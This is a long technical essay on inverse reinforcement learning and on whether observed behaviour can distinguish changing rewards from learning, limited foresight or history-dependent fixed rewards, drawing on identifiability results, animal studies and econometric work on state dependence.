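A person who is new to something changes her behaviour as she finds out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before deciding that she enjoys thrillers most. On the paper's account, her reward for each genre stayed fixed while she discovered what it was, though a recommendation system might mistake this for a change of taste.

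They ask what an observer can infer from such a person's actions without seeing her rewards, and consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may behave in any way, as long as the average reward she misses per choice shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner chooses noisily according to her current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates converge on the true values.

| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
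|---|---|---|
| Which action is best | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How often she would choose each action under the Boltzmann formula | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward for every action | Impossible | Guaranteed |

"Guaranteed" means that the observer's average error per step shrinks towards zero, and "impossible" that no method can achieve this for every such learner.

An observer can find a no-regret learner's best action by always guessing that it is the last action she took. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, these guesses lose at most 1 more in total reward, compared with the best action, than the learner herself lost. But the observer may never learn how much she values the other actions. Suppose a worker uses the same coffee machine every day from the first morning on. She may like that machine and dislike the others, or she may like them all equally, and in either case she loses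 no reward by using it. Watching her cannot show which is true, so any guess about the other machines could stay wrong forever.

A Boltzmann learner is more informative because she never stops making mistakes, and she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. The observer can count how often she has chosen each action and use the Boltzmann formula in reverse to estimate how much better one action is than another. Suppose one coffee machine is better than another by twice the noise scale, so that an experienced worker picks it 88% of the time. If a worker chooses at random on her first 20 visits and like an experienced worker after that, the estimated difference should be about 1.4 times the noise scale after 100 visits and 1.9 times after 1,000. The estimate gets closer to the true value of 2 because her early random choices become a smaller share of the total.

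This guarantee requires her to have tried every action, and the observer to know how noisy her choices are. It also assumes a fixed reward, so it can't show that the reward is fixed. If a worker's taste changed halfway through the record, from a strong preference for one machine to an equally strong preference for the other, the counts would be even and the observer would conclude that she didn't care.

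We can test whether learning or a change of reward explains a switch by giving the agent the relevant experience earlier. For example, a new worker could try both coffee machines several times on her first day. If she would otherwise have settled on the second machine in March because it took her that long to find out what its coffee was like, she should now settle on it in the first week. If her taste was going to change in March, trying both machines early should make little difference to when she switches.

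### Looking different distances ahead

Even someone with accurate beliefs and plenty of experience may not think equally far ahead in every situation. In the earlier example of the building with two coffee machines, the near machine is 4 steps away but far from the worker's desk, while the far one is 6 steps away and 1 step from her desk. If she counts only rewards within the next six steps, the near machine is worth 6.6 and the far one 5.3. If she looks one step further, the far machine's value rises to 10.1, because she now counts the reward for sitting down at her desk. She might therefore go to the far machine on a calm morning and the near one when she is in a hurry, even though the rewards are the same on both days.

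A non-anticipating worker whose reward switches from coffee to desk would also choose the near machine. But if the far machine were 5 steps away, with the desk still 1 step beyond it, the desk would be within 6 steps, so the hurried worker would go to the far machine. The non-anticipating worker would ignore the desk and still choose the near machine.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this kind to two video-game-like tasks. In one, 52 people crossed a road with traffic, and in the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every other car. The model has one fixed reward and four policies, each trained to maximise the total reward over a different number of steps. On the highway these ranged from 12 to 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. After training the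 policies, Kim and colleagues fitted a "router", a small network that weights the policies according to the current situation.

They tested the model on traffic situations they had kept out of the fitting, and counted how often its most probable action was the one the person took:

| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL method, unlimited planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
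| Four depths, weights fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Four depths, weights vary with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Comparing the third and fourth rows is the fairest test of whether depth varies from moment to moment, because those two models have the same policies. Varying the depth adds 3 to 4 percentage points. The rewards hardly changed. The full model's reward correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, close to the agreement between repeated runs of a single method. So quite different predictions can come from nearly the same reward.

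But this doesn't show that people's rewards stayed fixed, because the model assumes one shared reward and Kim and colleagues didn't compare it with one that switches rewards at a constant depth. A model that copies people's actions also predicted those actions better than any of the models with rewards. A policy's depth is only a loose measure of how far ahead it plans, since each policy also learns an estimate of the value beyond its last step. Near other vehicles, the fitted depth became shallower in the crossing task and deeper on the highway, but on the highway the size of each person's shift reproduced poorly between training runs.

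Kim and colleagues propose time pressure as a test. If rushing a worker makes her look less far ahead, it should change her choices that depend on later consequences, but not those with only immediate consequences. If rushing instead makes her want coffee more than usual, she should also choose it more often when coffee and a chair are both right in front of her.

### Engaged and disengaged mice

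Attention can also vary over time. Medical Xpress' *Study finds that mice can alternate between different perceptual decision-making strategies* (2022) describes a study led by Zoe Ashwood, who also helped develop dynamic IRL. Her team fitted hidden Markov models to the choices of mice and people who repeatedly responded to a sensory stimulus. In the mice, they found one "engaged" state, in which choices followed the stimulus closely, and several biased states with frequent errors. Each state lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, and the mice often switched several times in a session. Researchers had previously usually treated such errors as lapses occurring at random during the session.

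These models contain no reward. Each state has its own rule for turning the stimulus into a probability of choosing left or right, so a switch of state is a change of policy. That change could have several causes. Suppose a correct choice earns a mouse water worth 4 times the noise scale, and the mouse is 95% sure from the stimulus which side is correct. The difference in value between the sides is 4 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 3.6, and the Boltzmann formula gives 97% correct choices. If the mouse pays less attention and is only 72.5% sure, the difference falls to 1.8 and it chooses correctly 86% of the time. The same happens if it is still 95% sure but values the water half as much.

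Ashwood asked, but did not settle, whether the disengaged states were a form of exploration or, if they take less energy, the result of a limited energy budget. Exploration would leave the reward unchanged. A limited energy budget would too, if the reward includes a fixed penalty for effort and the state description includes how tired the animal is.

Later studies have looked for factors that accompany the switches. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* fitted a similar model to 123 mice and found two engaged states and two disengaged ones with strong biases. The model predicted new data better when the chance of switching could depend on the mouse's recent choices, rewards and stimuli. In rats, *Diurnal rhythms of choice* found states that differed mainly in how strongly the stimulus affected the choice. This again fits a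 change in engagement, but by the calculation above it would also fit a change in how much the animal wanted the reward.

A measurement that doesn't come from the choices themselves would help more. In *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, mice on a running wheel could lick left, lick right or not respond, in sessions long enough for them to range from drowsy to highly aroused. Arousal and movements unrelated to the task predicted changes in performance, which makes it less likely that the states are an artefact of the fitting. The value of water could still have changed, however, because a mouse that has drunk enough may also become drowsy.

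A more direct check would be to offer the mouse a free drop of water during a disengaged stretch, with no stimulus to judge. If it drinks as eagerly as it does when engaged, it still wants water, and its errors more likely occur because it is paying poor attention or is unwilling to make an effort. If it doesn't drink, water has become less valuable to it, and the experimenters would have to measure its thirst to find out whether one fixed reward could also explain that change.

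## How much can behaviour alone decide?

A mouse that makes more errors may want water less, pay less attention or be too tired to try, and the errors alone don't show which. The same problem arises with other agents. For the noisy agents that IRL usually assumes, we can write down every reward that fits a given policy. So many rewards fit that a changing reward and a fixed one can always fit equally well, unless the observer restricts the form of each.

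### All the rewards that fit one policy

Let the noise scale be 1 and use the soft Q, in which the value of a state is V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a). The Boltzmann policy then satisfies log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

An observer who knows the worker's policy, the building and γ knows everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that V could be any function of the state. To see why, pick any function v and use it in place of V to define r. Then r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) equals log π(a | s) + v(s). The probabilities π(a | s) add up to 1 over all actions, so the exponentials of log π(a | s) + v(s) add up to exp v(s), and v therefore solves the soft Bellman equation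 for r. That equation has only one solution, so v is the worker's value function and her policy is π.

The economists Magnac and Thesmar proved an earlier form of this result in 2002. As Kang restates it, two rewards produce the same policy exactly when they differ by Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) for some function Φ of the state.

Suppose the office has only two positions, the coffee machine and the desk. At each step the worker can stay or walk to the other position, and γ is 0.9. Wherever she is, 80% of the time she chooses the action that puts her at her desk. The table gives two of the rewards that fit this behaviour.

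| Position and action | Probability | Reward if v is 0 everywhere | Reward if v is 10 at the desk, 0 at the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Machine, walk to desk | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Desk, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Desk, walk to machine | 0.2 | −1.61 | 8.39 |

Under the first reward, she likes being at her desk, while under the second she hates walking to it and loves leaving it. With the second reward, staying at the machine is worth −1.61 and walking to the desk is worth −9.22 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.22. At the desk, staying is worth 0.78 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.78 and leaving is worth 8.39. The gap is 1.39 in both places, so she chooses the higher-valued action 80% of the time. Compared with the first reward, the second is 9 lower when she walks to the desk, 1 higher for every step she stays there and 10 higher when she leaves. Discounted back to the start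 of the walk, the increases are worth exactly 9, however long she stays.

More data doesn't help to identify the reward. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. For a building with 127 patches of floor and four directions, that leaves 127 of the 508 numbers free. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly treat the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent cares only about immediate rewards.

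### Adding time, or the whole past

If the policy changes from step to step, the formula only needs a time index:

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + vₜ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) vₜ₊₁(s′)

Any policy that gives every action a positive probability at every step therefore has a time-varying reward that produces it. This formula describes an anticipating agent, because vₜ₊₁ includes her later rewards. For a non-anticipating agent, applying the original formula separately to the policy at each moment also always gives such a reward.

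Now let the state be h, the whole history so far. One fixed reward is then enough:

R(h, a) = log π(a | h) + v(h) − γ Σ P(h′ | h, a) v(h′)

With soft values, the correction that let a planner imitate the non-anticipating worker with two coffee machines is a special case of this formula. In that case, v is the value she assigns to her position in her present mode. If v is zero everywhere, the formula rewards her just for doing what she was likely to do anyway.

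The explanations "she wanted something else by 9:40" and "she has one reward, which depends on where she has been" can give the same probability to every action she takes. If they do, they will also have the same held-out log-likelihood. A reward that depends only on position and the clock would not predict her actions well if she reached the coffee machine at different times on different mornings. But a hidden mode can change at different times too, and if nothing restricts when it changes, a model with a hidden mode can again predict her actions as well as one whose reward depends on where she has been.

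### Simplicity rules that disagree

The observer could choose the simplest account that fits, but that requires a way to measure simplicity. Suppose the worker makes 20 trips, alternating between the coffee machine and her desk. If each trip has its own destination reward, her reward switches 19 times. A reward machine needs two nodes, because arriving at one place makes the other the next goal.

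Now suppose she seeks coffee for 50 steps and then heads for her desk for good, although no event marks the change. One switch describes this perfectly. A reward machine that can only count steps needs 51 nodes, one for each of the first 50 steps and one for all the time afterwards. If it returned to an earlier node during the first 50 steps, it would repeat the same cycle forever and never reach the change. Counting either switches or nodes therefore favours a reward machine in the first case and a switching reward in the second, but neither count determines how many nodes one switch should be equivalent to.

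Comparing explanations by their length in bits gives a result that depends on which patterns the chosen language can describe in few bits. If the 20 trips take 200 steps, listing the times of 19 switches takes about 87 bits, while picking one of the 4,096 two-node machines with three labels and two reward values takes 12. For the single change, the time of the switch takes about 8 bits, while the arrows of an arbitrary 51-node machine take about 289. But a language with a built-in timer could express "wait 50 steps" in about as many bits as the switch time. Similarly, a switching model with a rule such as "change goals on arrival" needs only that rule for all 20 trips.

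### Finding the fewest switches

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives an exact algorithm for one of these rules. Given the transition probabilities and the agent's policy at each step, the algorithm finds a time-varying reward that reproduces the policy and changes as few times as possible.

The algorithm works backward from the last step, after which future value is zero. It first finds the longest final stretch that one fixed reward can explain. It checks a stretch by solving linear equations, because the time-indexed formula must give the same reward at every step, and the only unknowns are that reward and the values vₜ. If one reward explains steps 30 to 50, it also explains steps 35 to 50, so the algorithm can find the start of the stretch by repeatedly halving the range. It records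 a switch there and repeats the process on the earlier steps.

Taking the longest possible stretch each time gives the fewest switches. Counting back from the end, no other solution can start any stretch earlier than the corresponding one here, so none can cover the whole period with fewer.

The reward chosen for a later stretch sets the value at the end of the one before, which could be a problem. But if that value needs to change by w(s), one can add w(s) to every value in the earlier stretch and w(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) to its reward. The policy stays the same and the reward is still fixed within the stretch. The published proof adjusts the reward at only one step, so the reward would no longer be fixed. Adjusting it throughout the stretch repairs the proof. The method runs in polynomial time and finds the minimum number of switches, but other solutions with equally few switches may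 place them later.

The algorithm assumes that the agent anticipates. If the worker doesn't, and her policy is constant within each mode, one fixed reward still explains each stretch between switches, so the algorithm never finds more switches than she made. But the rewards it reports may be wrong, because they have to compensate for the foresight it wrongly assumes she has.

In practice an observer has to estimate the policy from recordings, so the researchers let each action's log-probability vary within a margin that shrinks with the number of visits. At their confidence level, an action the agent takes 20% of the time gets a margin of about ±0.54 after 1,000 visits to a square at a given step. They tested the algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid with five actions and 50 steps, using 10 reward functions that each switched five times. The agreement score in the table is 1 when the inferred stretches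 match the true ones and averages 0 for random labels.

| Trajectories | Switches found, out of 5 | Agreement with the true stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

When data were scarce, the algorithm missed real switches but did not report false ones, so finding a switch is stronger evidence than finding none. But eight million trajectories is far more than anyone could record from a worker or a mouse. The algorithm needs so many because it estimates a separate policy for every square at every step. It also pools trajectories by step, so it works only if the agent switches at the same steps in every trajectory.

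The same paper offers another rule, which counts how many different reward maps the agent uses and ignores how often their weights change. Under this rule, twenty alternating trips need only two maps. A slow drift from coffee to desk over 50 steps also needs only two, although it could require 49 switches. Finding the smallest number of maps is computationally hard in general, so the researchers minimise a convex approximation.

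### Is it the reward or the reasoning?

All of this assumes the Boltzmann policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* whether we could use simplicity to identify a person's reward without any such assumption about how well she pursues it. They represent her reasoning as a planner, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. Her biases, ignorance and short-sightedness are part of p. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) is her policy.

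Every policy has at least three compatible pairs that say nothing useful about the person:

- a planner that ignores the reward and always returns her policy, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever her policy does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward negated

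Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Given any compatible pair, one short instruction generates her policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more instructions then turn the policy into any of the three pairs above. So in a reasonable programming language, none of these three pairs can be much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

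A similar argument applies to the correct pair of planner and reward. Suppose we negate the reward and have the planner negate it again before using it. A worker who likes coffee and is good at getting it is then described as one who hates coffee and is terrible at avoiding it. The two descriptions are nearly the same length and imply exactly the same behaviour. The same double negation can hide a change of goal. If she seeks coffee until step 50 and avoids it afterwards, her reward may have changed sign, or it may have stayed the same while her planner started negating it.

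Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the useless ones. They point out that it would have to specify the exact size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate. What people count as irrational also varies between cultures, and even within one person when she hears an opposing argument. They don't prove the conjecture, and there are good objections to it.

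A complicated pair of planner and reward may still be the simplest way to generate complicated behaviour. Any program that reproduces a person's choices has to reproduce the effects of her biases, and the shortest one might do so by including something like a planner and a reward. The argument against relying on simplicity also seems to count against physics. One could "explain" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists every event, but few people conclude that simplicity is no help in finding the laws of nature.

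These objections weaken the conjecture but not the argument about the negated pair. Even if the correct pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be only a few symbols longer, and that small difference is a poor basis for deciding whether someone likes coffee. The comparison with physics is also limited, because the choice between the pairs can matter in practice. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, observes that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter which one we use. But a colleague who wants to do the worker a favour needs to know whether to bring her coffee or keep it away from her.

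Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about each other's motives, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

### When the assumption about behaviour is wrong

An observer who adopts a behavioural model relies on it being accurate enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exact conditions under which an error in the model leaves the inferred reward usable. They define "usable" in two ways: the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, or it ranks all policies in the same order.

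The assumption that the agent is always optimal is very fragile. The Boltzmann policy with the ordinary Q is robust to at least moderate errors, and the version with the soft Q is in between. None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions change the world.

The rewards an observer infers from behaviour depend on the discount factor, γ, that the observer assumes. Suppose the worker is equally likely to take a biscuit beside her or to walk three steps for coffee, and nothing else affects the choice. If her γ is 0.9, coffee is worth 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.4 biscuits to her. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.5 would infer that coffee is worth 8 biscuits. Both values of γ fit her choices, but the second wrongly implies that she would prefer one coffee to five biscuits when both were within reach.

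The result about how actions change the world also applies to the choice between switching and fixed rewards. If a worker doesn't anticipate changes in her modes, an observer who models her as knowing how they change has given her the wrong transition probabilities. The observer in the building with two coffee machines made this error.

These results classify two rewards as either equivalent or not, so they don't measure how large an error would be in practice. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) argues that better psychology can reduce misspecification but will never remove it, except perhaps in very narrow domains. He also notes that misspecification matters less to someone who only wants to imitate the agent, because a false reward may still be good enough for that.

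### What a restriction makes identifiable

If the observer accepts the Boltzmann policy with the soft Q, the discount factor and a fixed reward on the recorded state, one more restriction can be enough to determine the reward.

Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in every state. In a classic study of bus engines, that action was replacing the engine, and its reward came from the price of a new one. Kang shows how this determines everything else. If the known action a₀ has a reward of zero in every state, the formula becomes

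V(s) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′) − log π(a₀ | s)

which has exactly one solution. In the two-position office, suppose staying put is worth 0 in both places. V is then 16.1 at the machine and 2.2 at the desk, so walking to the desk is worth 13.9 and walking back is worth −13.9.

Alternatively, the observer may assume that the reward depends only on where she is. The same behaviour then implies that each step at the desk is worth 1.54 more than a step at the machine. Cao and colleagues give the condition for such a reward to exist, and not all behaviour meets it. For example, no such reward would fit if she stayed at her desk 90% of the time but still walked there from the machine only 80% of the time. When such a reward exists and each action has only one possible outcome, the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach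 both from the same state in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. In an office where she can also stand still, neighbouring patches of floor are always linked.

A known deadline can also determine a fixed reward. At the last step there is no future, so her choices reveal differences in immediate reward. At earlier steps, the way her choices depend on the time left reveals the rest, provided that she can reach enough of the building and her actions have sufficiently varied effects. (Seeing the same reward at work in a second environment would help in a similar way.)

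In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) give an efficient check for this case. On a 5 by 5 grid with four actions and 15 steps, they found that the policy determines the reward up to a constant, but not once they removed every chance of staying on the same square. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, an agent that always moves to a neighbouring square alternates between white and black. A bonus for every white square would add the same total to every route, so it would never affect the agent's behaviour.

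They also show how to test whether a time-varying policy could have come from a fixed reward. On their grid, a policy over 15 steps has 15 × 25 × 3 = 1,125 free probabilities, while a fixed reward has only 100 numbers, so most policies fail. If a worker's policy failed the test, the observer could rule out a fixed reward based on her position, given the other assumptions. But the observer still couldn't tell whether the worker's reward had switched or the cup was missing from the record.

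## Which tests on recorded behaviour separate the accounts?

If a worker's behaviour rules out a fixed reward on her position, her own earlier actions may have changed what she does now, or something she didn't cause may have changed. Economists have studied a version of this problem for decades. They call a causal effect of past choices on present ones "state dependence", and they worry that differences in taste can look just like it.

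Suppose half of a population buys brand A 90% of the time and brand B otherwise, while the other half buys A 10% of the time and B otherwise. No one's past purchases affect their next one. Someone who has just bought A has a 90% chance of belonging to the half that prefers A, so the chance that they buy A again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An observer who pools everyone's purchases will find that A follows A 82% of the time and follows B 18% of the time. Making everyone buy B today would not change what they buy tomorrow, even though the pooled data look as if buying A makes people want more of it.

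A single shopper can create the same illusion. Suppose she buys A 90% of the time in one hidden mode and 10% of the time in the other, with a 5% chance of changing mode between purchases. She then buys A after 79% of her A purchases and after 21% of her B purchases, even though no purchase affects the next.

### Four urns

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, describes the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from her own urn and puts it back, and a red ball stands for an event such as a year in work. If the contents of the urns are fixed, a person's past draws are informative only when the urns differ, because the draws then help to identify her urn. In another version, everyone starts with identical urns, but each red draw adds more red balls to that person's urn. In the last version, someone swaps a random handful of balls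 after each draw, whatever colour was drawn. Heckman reserves the term "true state dependence" for urns whose contents change because of what the person drew.

A test for state dependence can separate a change the office worker caused from one that would have happened anyway. A hidden mode that drifts by itself is the second kind of change, like the urn with random swaps. The cup she has fetched is the first kind, like the urn that gains red balls, because her own action put it in her hand. A mode that changes when she reaches the coffee machine is also the first kind, so the test can't separate a reward that switches at the machine from one fixed reward that depends on having been there.

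Heckman's data come from an American survey that recorded whether married women worked in each year. Of 198 women aged 45 to 59 in 1968, 101 worked in 1969, and 88 of those worked again in 1970. Only 6 of the other 97 worked in 1970. Lasting differences between the women must explain some of this persistence, and the order of their working years helps test whether they explain all of it. If each woman had her own fixed chance of working in any year, a woman who worked in two of the three years should be equally likely to have missed any one of them. In 1968–70, 8 of the older women worked only in the first two years, 10 only in the last two, and 1 only in the first and third. If the three patterns were equally likely, at most one of these 19 women would have missed the middle year only about 0.5% of the time. The corresponding counts for women aged 30 to 44 were 24, 20 and 5.

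Fixed differences are therefore an unlikely explanation for those years, although the pattern was weaker in 1971–73, when the younger women's counts were 8, 19 and 8. But we would expect unbroken runs of work both from women whose experience makes them more likely to work and from women whose circumstances drift, so the order of the years doesn't help to choose between those two explanations.

Heckman's fuller model allows for both, along with children, family income, education and local unemployment. He found a correlation of about 0.92 between the unmeasured influences on a woman's decision in one year and the next, and 0.85 over two years. A permanent trait plus fresh noise each year would give the same correlation over one year as over two. A drifting influence would give about 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.85 over two years, which fits well. After the model accounted for these influences, past work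 still increased present work among the older women, but the effect was weak among the younger ones. Estimates that handled the unmeasured influences badly greatly overstated the effect of past work.

This is good evidence that drift matters. The evidence for true state dependence relies more on the model, which assumes a particular statistical form for the drift and uses three years of choices per woman. Without some such restriction, recorded choices can't separate state dependence from drift. For the shopper with two hidden modes, we can calculate the chance that she buys A after every possible sequence of purchases. A second shopper could have no modes, but be influenced by her past purchases so that she has exactly those chances. The two shoppers' records would have the same statistics however long the observer watched.

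### A push from outside

The two shoppers would behave differently if someone changed their purchases. Suppose a shop puts A on sale, then returns it to full price. The sale is good enough that the shopper with hidden modes buys A 99% of the time when she prefers it and 50% of the time when she prefers B. Buying A in the sale is then much weaker evidence about her mode than buying it at full price. But if a shopper's purchases affect her later ones, it shouldn't matter why she bought A.

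The table compares three explanations. The third assumes that only the most recent purchase matters, and that its effect is as strong as it appears to be for the shopper with hidden modes.

| Explanation | Buys A next, after A at full price | Buys A next, after A in the sale | Buys A twenty purchases after A at full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between shoppers | 82% | 63% | 82% |
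| Drifting taste in each shopper | 79% | 62% | 54% |
| Real effect of the last purchase | 79% | 79% | 50% |

The last column separates fixed from drifting tastes quite well, but a real effect of past purchases could also build up over many purchases and fade slowly. The sale is more informative because it changes the shopper's history for a reason unrelated to her taste. Statisticians would call the sale an instrument because it affects the next purchase only by changing the last one.

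Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, used price cuts in this way. They studied household purchases of everyday packaged goods, including margarine and orange juice, for which people tend to buy the brand they bought before. To account for lasting differences in taste, they let preferences vary across households without assuming a bell curve. They then tested whether drifting tastes caused the repeat buying, in which case households should be less likely to repeat a purchase prompted by a price cut than one made at full price. They concluded that the inertia was real state dependence, because it remained after they controlled for lasting differences in taste, and drifting tastes did not explain it.

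This kind of test could go wrong in a few ways. If the sale is still on at the next purchase, it will cause some of the repeat buying. A household that stocks up may also wait longer before buying again, which gives its taste more time to drift. And a shopper who thinks "I only bought it because it was cheap" may become less attached to the brand than one who paid full price. Less repeat buying after a sale could therefore mean either drifting taste or weaker attachment, but equal repeat buying is hard to explain by drift.

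Real state dependence can have several causes. Dubé and colleagues considered search costs, learning about brand quality, and loyalty, in which buying or using a brand changes the household's preferences. Their data were consistent with loyalty but not with the other two. Inertia from learning should fade as people gain experience, but inertia from loyalty need not. This distinction also matters for the office worker, because learning would change her beliefs but not her reward. Even finding loyalty doesn't settle whether a reward has changed, because loyalty can be described either as a preference that changes with every purchase or as a single fixed reward on a state that includes the last brand bought.

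### Starting in the middle

Most records begin after the behaviour does. A shopper's first recorded purchase follows years of earlier ones, so the brand she last bought before the record began partly reflects her taste. A model that treats that brand as unrelated to her taste will attribute some of the effect of taste to that earlier purchase.

Heckman had this problem with women who had worked before the survey started, and he used their other characteristics to predict their earlier experience. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) used simulations and real shopping records to study the bias it causes in brand-choice models. They found that popular simple fixes were likely to leave a bias even in relatively long records, and that it could change the estimated state dependence by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Their solution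 estimates the unknown starting state by sampling possible starting states along with the model's other unknowns, so the results reflect the uncertainty about where each household began.

The same applies to a reward machine or a hidden mode. If the recording starts at ten o'clock, the worker may already have had her coffee. If so, an observer who assumes she starts in node 0 will misread her first turn. One mistake in hundreds of turns does little harm, but if the observer cuts her morning into many short recordings and assumes each one starts in node 0, the mistakes could make up a large share of the data.

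### Does the past still matter?

Often the record contains nothing like a sale. An observer can still test whether the recorded state is sufficient, by asking whether the agent's history helps to predict her action once her present state is known. The null hypothesis is

P(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …) = P(aₜ | sₜ)

This is a Markov property of the policy. A full test of whether an MDP fits the data would also check whether the next state depends only on the present state and action. This holds trivially in the office, because turning left at the junction always leads to the same place. An observer who tested only how her body moves through the building, given her actions, would find nothing missing from the state.

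One version of the test uses a forward model to predict the present action from the present state, and a backward model to predict some earlier event from the same state. If the null hypothesis is true, the errors of the two predictions should be unrelated, so their products should average zero. They should still average zero if only one of the models is right, which is useful when the observer has to estimate both.

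Suppose the worker passes the junction 40 times, half of them on the way back from the coffee machine. Given only that she is at the junction, the forward model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a right turn, and the backward model assigns 0.5 to her having come from the machine. Every error is therefore either 0.5 or −0.5. If she makes the appropriate turn 95% of the time, the two errors have the same sign on 95% of visits, and their product averages 0.95 × 0.25 − 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.225. Under the null hypothesis, the average would be zero, with a standard error of 0.25/√40 ≈ 0.04. The result is more than five standard errors from zero, so her position alone is clearly not enough to predict her behaviour.

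For larger problems, the observer can use machine-learning models to make the two predictions and can check many features of the past at once. This test shows whether any of the chosen features matter, whereas the pairwise test for learning reward machines compares particular histories. With either test, the observer should test each person separately or give each person her own baseline. Otherwise, the population with fixed tastes for A and B would fail the test, even though nobody's choices there depend on her past.

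Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that something is missing from the recorded state, but not what. The test would reject it for the office worker if she had a hidden mode, if her reward depended on the cup or on the order of events, or if she were looking for her newspaper, because in all four cases her past would help to forecast her turns. Failing to reject it is weak evidence that nothing is missing when there are few visits, or when the observer didn't include the relevant part of the past.

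The test becomes more useful when the observer repeats it with more variables in the state. If adding the time of day makes no difference but adding the cup removes the dependence on history, the cup is a good candidate for the missing variable. But on ordinary mornings she has a cup exactly when she has been to the machine, so the observer can't tell whether the cup or the visit matters. The observer could separate the two by looking at mornings when a colleague took her cup on the way back, or by handing her a cup at the front door.

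The observer can also add recent positions one at a time until the test stops rejecting, but this can give a misleading length for the agent's memory. For the shopper with two hidden modes, no fixed number of past purchases captures everything her history reveals about her mode, though each earlier purchase adds less. With more data, the test would keep rejecting until more purchases were added, so the same shopper would seem to have a longer memory.

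### Likelihood when the answer is known

Held-out log-likelihood is a more common way to compare models. The observer fits each model to part of the record and scores the probability it gives to the rest. Small differences in the average can matter a great deal, since an advantage of 0.01 per step makes a 500-step recording about 150 times as probable. But the score measures how well a model predicts actions, and the aim is to learn about rewards. Simulations, where researchers know the true rewards, can show how closely better predictions of actions go with more accurate estimates of rewards.

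Ke and colleagues tested SWIRL on a simulated agent in a 5 by 5 grid that switched between two goals, reaching water and going home. In water mode, the agent earned a reward for arriving at the water or leaving it, but not for staying there, so the reward depended on its previous position. It usually switched to home mode after reaching the water, and back to water mode after getting home. The researchers generated 200 trajectories of 500 steps each and fitted a single-reward model and four switching models to 80% of them.

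| Does switching depend on location? | Does the reward depend on the previous position? | Segments recovered reliably? | Rewards recovered accurately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four switching models predicted held-out behaviour better than the single-reward model, and adding either kind of history dependence improved the predictions further. The model with both kinds predicted best and was the only one to recover the rewards accurately, so choosing the model with the highest likelihood would have given the right answer in this case.

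The third row shows that a model can find when the agent changed goals and still be wrong about what the goals were. Ke and colleagues attribute the poor segments in the first two rows to the rule that the agent gets water only once per visit. That can't be the main reason, since the model in the third row also ignores the rule and still finds the segments. More likely, the switches depended on location and the first two models didn't allow for that.

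The best model also had a large advantage, because the simulated agent met its assumptions and didn't plan for its next mode. Ke and colleagues didn't include an agent with one fixed reward that planned over its position, its previous position and its need for water. Such an agent might also have looked like a switcher. The simulation shows that likelihood can choose between versions of a switching model when one of them is true. It doesn't test whether likelihood would notice that switching was the wrong kind of model. (Real data bring other problems: in one set of mouse recordings, adding history to the reward lowered the score, which Ke and colleagues blame on the way they had merged repeated behaviours.)

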